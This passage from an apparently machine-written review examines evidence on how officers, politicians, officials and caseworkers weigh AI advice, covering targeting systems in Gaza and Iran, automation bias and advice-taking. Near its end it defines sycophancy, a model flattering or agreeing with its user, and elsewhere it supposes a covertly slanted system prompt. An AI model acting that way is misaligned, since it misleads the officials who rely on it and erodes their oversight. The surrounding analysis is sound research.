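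The third row is harder to interpret. According to the article, the researchers counted only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 percent of them, which gives about 1,580 rounds before excluding cases of agreement. The same calculation gives about 520 for the cadets. Those numbers almost match the totals in the table, but excluding cases of agreement should have made the totals roughly half as large, since the recommendations were right or wrong at random.

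The people who "did not follow right advice" therefore probably include many whose answer was already right before they saw the advice. If so, the 44 and 45 percent are not rates of algorithm aversion. Only about half of the rounds had right advice, so any group that seldom changes its answers would score a little under 50 percent. The researchers conclude that the cadets' training made them less prone to automation bias but no more willing to accept good advice. The difference in automation bias is well supported, but the finding about good advice may result from how they counted.

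On the same totals, the cadets may instead have been better than the public at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, not just more stubborn. If exactly half the recommendations were right, the cadets switched to a right answer in about 29 rounds and to a wrong one in 20, while the public did so in about 78 and 143. But a slightly uneven split could change the cadets' figure of 29 by ten or more, so the published totals aren't enough to settle the question.

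### Why the cadets did better

The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the description said it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. In real life, a well-tested system usually deserves more trust, so this is a good habit. In the experiment it didn't help, because the description had no bearing on whether the recommendation was right. (The article's summary tables put the overall rate of switching about twice as high in both groups, so the comparison is safer than the levels.)

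The cadets were also both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public. The share of cadets who agreed that AI has many beneficial uses exceeded the share who disagreed by about 88 percentage points, compared with 73 points among the public. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 7 points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

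It is unclear whether knowing more about AI explains the difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets are further along the curve from the nine-country survey. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the survey's index, which is past the peak of about 0.2 in the survey's simple averages but close to the peak of about 0.42 in its statistical model. Within the West Point study, people's background in AI didn't predict how often they followed wrong advice.

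The two groups differed in other ways that could explain the result. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues are right that the aircraft task doesn't depend on current technology, but people's willingness to believe a machine does. More than half of the cadets invited by email didn't complete the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and the statistical model didn't adjust for country.

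The difference in practice accuracy may matter most. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public got 52 percent, so the cadets might have resisted wrong advice simply because they could see that it was wrong. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment removes only part of skill's influence. The public's score was barely better than guessing even though the practice rounds had no time limit, which also suggests that some people weren't trying very hard.

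The study covered in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) doesn't show that training made the difference, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point. Horowitz told the outlet that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets were also about 22 years old and had not yet commanded anyone.

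### Labels on a gunsight

Another experiment on future officers found that AI information made no difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in charge of a simulated remote weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which actors played a stranger approaching a friendly soldier. The trainee could aim and shoot with a mouse, but the rules allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

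In the first set of clips, the stranger might be carrying a rifle or a camera, and in the second, a gun or a phone. Some clips had no AI. Others showed boxes and labels around objects, as real object-recognition software would, and the labels were either correct or wrong. The researchers decided in advance which choice the rules of engagement and the law of war required in each clip, then compared how often trainees made that choice with and without the labels.

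Dobos and colleagues detected no effect from the labels, good or bad. They think the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to disregard them. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. Still, the experiment could have missed a small effect, because 81 people watching 12 clips each made only 972 decisions in total, divided among three kinds of label and several other variations.

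The labels were also easy to ignore because they only named objects and included no advice on whether to shoot, and the trainees could see the rifle or camera for themselves. Participants in the aircraft task had seen only part of the aircraft for a few seconds, and the AI gave them a direct answer. An officer choosing targets from intelligence files often has neither a clear view nor an independent answer.

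### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) comes closest to that situation. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system for choosing targets, according to the abstract as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In the basic comparison, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants judge simulated strikes using intelligence from either an AI or human analysts, and the researchers look at which source they defer to more.

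*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

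The finding counts against a common assumption in legal writing on the subject, that people will believe a targeting recommendation because it comes from a machine. But it doesn't show that the participants examined the recommendations carefully. Suppose officers approve 95 percent of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 90 percent of those that an AI recommends. They would count as averse to the algorithm, even though they reject few recommendations from either source.

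The lower approval rate also doesn't show that the officers were wrong to be wary. Unlike the aircraft task, a strike in a survey has no known correct answer, and it may be sensible to doubt an unexplained recommendation to kill someone. It is also unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement. According to the abstract, the extra information led to "more thoughtful evaluations", and officers who can see the evidence can at least question it. But the detail might also make them more willing to approve a bad target. In medicine, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

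### Approvals within seconds

In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports their claims that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that an internal check found about one in ten identifications wrong, and that one officer spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target. He said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. According to Fortune (2024), the officers mostly just confirmed that the target was a man.

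Fortune adds that it could not verify these accounts, and none of the sources is named. The Israeli military disputes them. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts had to investigate suggestions independently. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports a similar denial in response to a recent film. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, say the reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

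The accounts, if accurate, can still be consistent with the experiment, partly because the experiment compared trust in an AI with trust in human analysts, while the officers described how little they checked. Officers under pressure to approve targets might hurry through a human analyst's list just as fast.

The number of targets also matters. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. A survey participant can consider each strike without a backlog building up. Participants who know they are being studied may also take more care than they would on a night shift.

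A third difference is that officers in a war follow rules that someone else has set. Two of the +972 sources said that early rules permitted attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays testimony to Haaretz that the military loosened its targeting rules after the October 2023 attack and brought reservists who had never served in intelligence into targeting work. Someone who approves a name in seconds because the procedure allows it may not particularly trust the software. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction and would attribute this kind of over-reliance to the organisation's decisions rather than the operator's automation bias.

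The mood of a country at war could matter too. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, participants in the *Black Box Warfare* study who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. This account is second-hand, but it fits the testimony from Gaza, in which the desire to hit many targets seems to have come from people.

No study has tested these explanations against each other. That would require varying the number of targets, the time available and the rules, and including some targets that an attentive officer should reject. The experiment is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer intelligence from a machine, but weak evidence about how carefully a tired targeting team checks it.

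### More targets, even with careful officers

Even officers who distrust an AI may approve many more strikes because of it. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI finds 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. If officers approved the AI's targets at half the rate they approved the analysts', they would still approve about 90 times as many strikes. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, described an even larger jump during an operation in 2021, from 50 targets a year to 100 in one day.

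Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany argue that this threatens a restraint that the law of war takes for granted. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to, and in the past armies often lacked the capacity to find and attack every target. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and he doesn't settle whether an army set on widespread destruction would have caused much less of it without AI.

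Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, human approval does not slow the process and may even help to justify it.

### What officers say they trust

Lushenko (2025) studied US officers' attitudes with a conjoint experiment, in which people evaluate imaginary options whose features vary at random. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters. An article that McGowan reproduces, apparently by Lushenko himself, describes research on how officers' trust in AI depends on the level of decision-making at which the military uses it and on the type of human oversight. The article defines trust as the belief that the technology will reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals.

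Kahn and colleagues say this work and an earlier study of cadets show that military people trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen. The cadets in their own study fit that description, since they were excited about AI but doubted its accuracy.

Such attitudes could influence which systems an army buys and what safeguards it demands, but they are a poorer guide to what an officer will do with a particular recommendation. The intelligence staff in Hood's experiments reported relying more on AI advice in one format, yet their answers were no closer to the advice when it came in that format. An officer can also say in a survey that humans must oversee AI, and then approve a system's suggestions when overseeing it.

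### An adviser that answers objections

In these experiments, the AI supplied a one-line recommendation, a label on an object or intelligence about a target. None tested a language model that makes a case to a senior officer, answers her objections and can continue the discussion the next day. Armed forces already use such models. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military combined Anthropic's Claude with Maven to select and prioritise targets in Iran and Venezuela. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran.

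*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans will always decide what to shoot, while AI reduces work that used to take hours or days to seconds. The experiments give some reason to think that humans will use their own judgement, but a language model might overcome the kinds of resistance the experiments found. The Israeli participants' wariness disappeared when they received more detail, and a language model can supply as much detail as an officer asks for. The cadets could check the AI's answer against a picture of an aircraft, but a general deciding which bridge to destroy first has nothing comparable to check it against.

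Senior officers might be harder to convince than cadets because they have seen plans fail and are used to questioning their staff. But they might question the model less if they are short of time or if it has given them useful answers for months. Kahn and colleagues call for studies of mid-career and late-career officers, who might be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets.

A model that ranks targets can also influence an officer by placing some near the bottom of the list. Suppose the model ranks a missile launcher 900th because it has mistaken the launcher for a lorry. An officer who checks only the first fifty targets will not see the mistake, however careful or sceptical of AI she is. Neither the West Point study nor the Israeli experiment tested this kind of influence, because the first could measure only commission errors and the second asked about strikes already on the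 screen.

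## Do politicians, civil servants and analysts judge evidence differently from the public?

Researchers have seldom tested civilian officials with AI, but they have often studied how officials read statistics, revise their beliefs and use advice from other people. Those studies matter here because language models persuade largely by presenting evidence. If officials handle evidence much as voters do, we can learn more about officials from persuasion experiments on the public than it first seems.

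### The same experiment on two groups

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer published a meta-analysis of studies that had run parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. For each pair of experiments, he compared the treatment effect (how much the treatment changed responses) among elites with the effect among citizens. Suppose that mentioning likely casualties reduces public support for a military strike from 60 to 50 percent, and elite support from 40 to 30 percent. Elites support the strike less than the public does, but the information lowers support by 10 points in both groups, so the difference in treatment effects is zero.

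Only 19 of Kertzer's 162 differences, or 11.7 percent, were statistically significant after he adjusted for the number of comparisons. Without that adjustment, about 8 of 162 would look significant by chance even if elites and citizens were identical. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) reanalysed the data in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* and report that this result survives many robustness tests.

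A persuasive effect is a treatment effect too, so Kertzer's result is the best general reason to expect a chatbot to move officials about as much as it moves the public. However, elite samples are often small, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Suppose an experiment has 200 officials and 2,000 citizens, with half of each in the control group, and asks a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The effects on officials and citizens would have to differ by more than 14 percentage points to be statistically significant, even before any adjustment. If a chatbot changed the answers of 10 percent of citizens and no officials, the experiment would usually miss the difference. Still, a large and consistent gap should have shown up somewhere in the 162 comparisons, so the full set is more informative than any single comparison.

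Elites and the public often hold different opinions on foreign policy, but Kertzer found that their attitudes were similar once he controlled for demographic characteristics. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of these gaps to "basic compositional differences" rather than to expertise. The blog post concludes that elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group. That goes further than the data, since two groups can hold the same opinion for different reasons. But the finding does show that when officials differ from survey participants, expertise is not necessarily the cause. The national-security professionals who discounted advice in the forecasting study, for example, were nearly all men.

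### Evidence that contradicts an ideology

If elites react much as the public does, they may also share its faults. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 954 Danish politicians, who compared performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and said which had done better. The figures had only one correct interpretation. In some versions, one supplier was public and the other private, a choice that divides left and right. Suppose 89 percent of parents are satisfied with a private school and 78 percent with a municipal one. A politician who prefers municipal schools should still be able to say that the private school has more satisfied parents.

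The politicians' interpretations of the evidence depended heavily on their prior attitudes. According to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, this was true for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and the results were largely the same among ordinary voters.

The researchers had expected that enough evidence would overcome these attitudes. In a third experiment, they varied the amount of information while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. Politicians who received more information relied on their attitudes more, as a summary by PoliSciData also reports. This is a reason to doubt that making many factual claims, the most successful AI tactic with the public, would work on politicians whose ideology the claims contradict, since more facts may just give them more to choose from.

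Unlike a table of figures, though, a chatbot can answer objections. In the conspiracy experiments, models changed firmly held beliefs by responding to each person's own reasons. The Danish result also suggests that politicians who misread figures they dislike are unlikely to look hard for faults in figures they like, so a chatbot might meet little resistance if it pushed them further in the direction they already lean.

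Requiring politicians to justify their decisions may not reduce this bias either. *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, by Christensen and Moynihan, found politicians more resistant than the public to attempts to reduce it. Politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information. They are used to defending positions, so being asked for reasons may prompt them to build a case instead of rereading the numbers. This is evidence against the idea that accountability makes officials check an AI's claims, at least for elected officials on ideological questions.

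### How far officials update

*Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, found that staff of the World Bank and the United Kingdom's Department for International Development showed confirmation bias in line with their ideology, even though they don't have to win elections and both institutions had an explicit mission to use evidence impartially. In one test, the staff interpreted the same numbers less accurately when they were told the numbers showed the results of a minimum wage than when they were told the numbers showed the results of a skin cream. *The Biases of Policymakers*, an abstract of the same work, adds that the staff were sensitive to sunk costs, which are money already spent that can't be recovered.

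Discussion among the professionals seemed to reduce some of these biases. An official who takes her draft to a chatbot instead of a colleague might lose that benefit, particularly if the chatbot tends to agree with her.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examined how policymakers, policy practitioners and researchers revise their beliefs after seeing the results of academic studies. The policymakers started out more optimistic about development programmes and more certain of their views than the other groups, though they reported being less familiar with the programmes. Participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad, and they paid little attention to confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is.

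A standard rule shows what ignoring precision costs. If *b* is the uncertainty (standard deviation) of a person's belief and *e* is the uncertainty of the study's estimate, the study should get a weight of

*w* = *b*² / (*b*² + *e*²)

Suppose an official expects free school meals to raise attendance by 5 points, give or take 2, and a study finds a rise of only 1 point. If the study's uncertainty is 1 point, she should give it a weight of 4/5 and lower her estimate to 1.8 points. If its uncertainty is 4 points, she should give it a weight of 1/5 and lower her estimate only to 4.2. If she ignores precision, she will make the same revision in both cases, and a chatbot could sway her about as much with a figure from a tiny study as with one from a large study.

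Under this rule, people who are more certain are harder to persuade, even if their certainty is unjustified. If the official's own uncertainty were 1 point instead of 2, the precise study would get a weight of only 1/2, and her estimate would fall to 3 points. She would be less swayed by any study, whether it was misleading or sound. Because the policymakers were more certain but less familiar with the programmes, their resistance would be a poor sign of knowledge.

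### The same choice in different words

Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 risky choices to intelligence agents, college students and other adults, and found that the agents were more sensitive to wording, even though their work trains them to weigh uncertain evidence. A well-known problem of this type concerns a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, people choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other version describes the same options in terms of deaths: either 400 people die for certain, or there is a two-in-three chance that all 600 die.

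The versions differ only in wording, and every option saves 200 people on average. Yet people tend to choose the certain option when the problem describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes deaths. The wording affected the agents' choices more than the students', and the agents were more confident. Reyna and colleagues explain this by proposing that people rely more on intuition as they gain experience, so they give more weight to the gist of a problem, such as "some people are saved" against "some people die", and less to the exact numbers.

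The result needs to be repeated with more agents. The study tested only 36, all from one unnamed federal agency, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2013), and they may have differed from the students in more than experience. If the result holds, it suggests a form of influence that fact-checking would miss. A chatbot that summarises an agent's options has to describe the outcomes as gains or losses, and both descriptions are true, so its wording could influence the choice even if nobody told it to persuade.

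### Research that mayors acted on

Officials sometimes change their minds, and their policies, because of new evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and their mayors. Mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they updated their beliefs in response. They also gave more weight to studies with larger samples, which suggests that officials can take precision into account when it is presented as simply as the number of people studied.

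In another experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters, which is a change in government policy rather than in survey ratings.

The mayors and the Danish politicians faced different kinds of evidence. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and don't conflict with either side's ideology, whereas the Danish figures could embarrass one side. The researchers also worked with the mayors' own national confederation, which the mayors had reason to trust. A chatbot might have as much success with such practical advice, but it would not have the confederation's endorsement, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

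### Power and advisers

Senior officials hold power as well as knowledge, and power seems to make people listen less. In 2011, Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison, Naomi Rothman and Jack Soll published four studies of power and advice-taking. In one, professionals rated their own power, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. In two others, the researchers varied how much power participants felt they had. People with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In the final study, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate answers.

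Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick reported in 2012 that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as well as novices, while other people gave experts more weight. They traced this partly to competitiveness. Powerful participants paid more attention to expert advice when the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative towards their advisers. (The caution about the anxiety experiments applies here too, since Gino was an author of both, but she did not take part in See's studies.)

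None of these experiments used officials or AI advisers. If the findings carry over, a minister would be less likely than a junior official to adopt a chatbot's advice, whether good or bad. But competitiveness might matter less with software, because a minister may not see a chatbot as a rival for credit or status. She could then consider the chatbot's advice while dismissing a civil servant's warning that it is wrong.

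### Advice that fits a stereotype

People can resist a machine's advice in general and still accept it when it confirms what they already believe. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

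In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 citizens, people did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference to this pattern.

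The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who also did not favour the algorithm and showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results. This explanation is plausible, but the study had no sample of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. The civil servants may have been less selective all along, or they may have recognised what the survey was testing. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from citizens, and selective adherence among officials remains only a possibility.

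Selective adherence differs from automation bias, which is trusting a system too much whatever it recommends. Someone with selective adherence judges the advice by its conclusion. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. One official follows 30 percent of the wrong predictions in each group. Another follows 20 percent of those about majority teachers and 40 percent of those about minority teachers. Each makes 60 errors, so an audit that counted only total errors would give them the same result, even though the second official wrongs twice as many minority teachers as majority ones.

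The remedies would differ too. A general warning that halved both of the second official's rates would leave the same two-to-one imbalance, with 10 errors about majority teachers and 20 about minority teachers. Making the algorithm equally accurate for both groups wouldn't remove the imbalance either if it still made some errors, because the imbalance comes from which predictions she chooses to believe. To find the problem, an organisation would have to compare how she treats similar advice about majority and minority teachers.

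The Danish politicians showed a related pattern, but with ideology instead of ethnicity. They accepted or misread figures depending on which side the figures favoured. Someone who knew what such an official already believes could use AI to mislead her even if she did not trust the system.

### Language models in government work

No published experiment seems to measure how far serving civilian officials change their views after a conversation with a language model. The closest large experiment is about productivity. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to test JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 court rulings and statutes before it answers.

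The researchers randomly divided 1,559 serving trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. The first 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, including how to check its citations. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT. The judges had on average 11.5 years' experience, but only about a quarter were familiar with language models beforehand.

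Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's total. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments rose slightly. To measure quality, the researchers used GPT to compare each judge's opinions from before and after the training. Its ratings matched two Pakistani lawyers' combined assessment 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0 percent).

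None of these measures shows whether JudgeGPT changed which outcome a judge favoured. The researchers did not plant wrong answers, and the appeal rate is a rough guide to errors, because a well-written but mistaken judgment might discourage an appeal. They found little evidence of change in how the judges wrote about gender and religion, although the opinions contained more AI-generated text. That is mildly reassuring about accidental influence, but the study did not test a model that had been deliberately slanted.

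The judges mainly used JudgeGPT for legal research and help with writing. The specific training moved them towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to catch. It may have reduced their exposure to bad advice without making them better at recognising it. The judges could neither see nor edit the model's standing instructions. These were harmless, such as to cite only the cases supplied to it, but a slanted instruction would have reached 1,377 judges at once.

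Smaller projects also do not measure persuasion. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), a Central Bank of Ireland study, measured how AI affected performance on complex tasks. *Trust the messenger*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes an experiment in which more than 350 people, including policymakers and academics, judged research blog posts written by humans or ChatGPT. They rated ChatGPT's posts slightly lower, and telling them that AI had been used seemed to remove the difference, but the evidence for both effects was weak. A planned trial, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (AEA RCT Registry), would give about 30 Sri Lankan officials an AI tool for finding research and compare their policy documents with those of 30 others. With groups that small, a difference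 would have to be about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant.

The best evidence on wrong chatbot advice in this kind of work comes from people outside government. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for food stamps. Most also saw a suggestion with each question. The researchers had written these suggestions in advance, some right and some wrong, but presented them as a chatbot's.

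| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The caseworkers made both kinds of mistake, ignoring some good advice and following some bad advice. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly (compared with 22 percent for caseworkers without suggestions). Wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the easy questions, which caseworkers without suggestions answered best. The true drop may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers classed questions as easy using the scores of the same small group that served as the comparison. Still, caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions about rules they knew well enough to apply alone.

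Government staff who decide on food-stamp applications have more training in these rules and cover fewer programmes, so they might do better. They might also be harder to help if they are as sure of their answers as the policymakers were of theirs about development programmes.

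## Do trust and daily use leave officials more exposed?

In most experiments so far, people used an AI they had never used before, for no more than an hour or so. Officials increasingly work with the same chatbot for months. Over that time, they could either learn where it makes mistakes or stop checking its answers.

### What officials use language models for

The best-documented large user of AI is the US Department of Defense. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that the department had only 80,000 AI users that month. By June 2026, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael, 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI every day. The daily figure is probably exaggerated, because the department announced at about the same time that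 just over 1.6 million people had ever used the platform. Use has since grown to more than 2 million people in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Michael mostly described office work, such as staff using the models to write job descriptions, or to draft an annual report to Congress from a pile of papers in five hours instead of 200. About 50,000 people had signed up for training, or one for every 30 users.

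The State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, for research and drafting. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* says it has reached 62,000 employees, who report saving an average of two hours a week. If all of them saved that much, the total would be more than 6 million hours a year, but the fund projects just under 2 million for 2026, so many of the 62,000 probably use it only occasionally. A cable described in Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) said StateChat would also help choose who sits on the panels that decide promotions.

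Intelligence agencies disclose less. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he expects AI "coworkers" to help draft key judgments, the conclusions readers see first. He also said they wouldn't do the analysts' thinking for them. These statements are hard to reconcile if analysts see a draft judgment before reaching their own.

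Some leaders consult chatbots themselves. While he was Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson said he often used them for another point of view, UNN reports, citing the Guardian. Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of US Eighth Army in South Korea, told DefenseScoop in October 2025 that "Chat and I are really close lately". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot. Yet AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that when the campaign group requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Official records may therefore miss the uses most likely to influence a decision.

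### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Press accounts of the US campaign in Iran agree that officers used the language model Claude in wartime planning, but disagree on how much it influenced what they hit. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's account, cites unnamed people who say that Claude, paired with the Maven targeting system, was in daily use across most of the military. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to identify targets, among other things. Michael says that people draw up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI then helps decide when to strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) concludes that Claude is an add-on that makes Maven easier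 to operate and does not recommend targets itself.

The same article discusses a missile strike that killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed that it had been fenced off years earlier. Defense One plausibly argues that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could check it. But the known error was in the agency's data, and the article doesn't show that a language model introduced it or persuaded anyone.

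A better-known but unproven claim is that a chatbot supplied the formula for the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. The formula divided America's trade deficit with a country by its imports from that country, then halved the result to get the tariff rate. Observers found that several chatbots suggested much the same method when asked how to fix trade deficits. But the method is simple enough for a person to have thought of it, and the chatbots may have learned it from people who had. AlgorithmWatch, which uses the case as its opening example, calls the claim "admittedly unprovable".

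### Why people check a reliable system less

Psychologists studied trust in automation long before chatbots. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed most of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but caught most of them when its reliability varied. People who only had to watch the engines did well in both cases, so many researchers concluded that overreliance happened when people had to do several tasks at once.

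David Lyell and Enrico Coiera challenged that view in a 2017 review of 40 studies. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, usually in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and usually where the system's answer was complicated to check. Much of what officials ask of chatbots is also complicated to check. To be sure that a summary of 200 pages leaves out nothing important, an official has to read the 200 pages. However, few of the studies compared errors statistically with a control group, and all of them predate today's language models.

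Newer evidence suggests that better systems can make people more careless. In an experiment Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported in 2022, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs with help from AIs of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse one, and the effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. People more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, and those more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey can't show whether the confidence came before the difference in thinking, and people may misjudge how hard they think.

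Suppose an official gets 1,000 answers from a chatbot and finds every error in the answers she checks. As the model improves, she checks fewer of them.

| | Wrong answers | Share checked | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better model, same checking | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| Better model, less checking | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| Excellent model, no checking | 15 | 0% | 15 |

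The better model makes 60 percent fewer errors, but more errors get past her. This happens whenever the share of answers she leaves unchecked grows by a larger factor than the errors shrink. Here the unchecked share grows from 20 to 70 percent, a factor of 3.5, while the errors fall by a factor of only 2.5. The last row shows that a good enough model is safer unchecked than the first model was with careful checking, so the problem need not be permanent. It can return if she then asks five times as many questions, or if the remaining errors are the most serious ones.

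Checking less can even be sensible for her. If a check takes 5 minutes and an undetected error takes her 100 minutes to fix later, checking saves time only when more than 5 percent of answers are wrong. At 6 percent she should check everything, and no errors pass. At 4 percent she should check nothing, because repairing the 40 errors that pass in every 1,000 answers takes 4,000 minutes, while checking all the answers would take 5,000. But an official's errors often affect other people too. If a wrong figure in a briefing misleads the minister, the harm could be far greater than 100 minutes of her time.

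### When the model agrees

People have a reason to trust a chatbot that is usually right, but they can also come to trust one because it usually agrees with them, whether or not it is right. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user "sycophancy", and since 2025 several teams have measured how it affects people.

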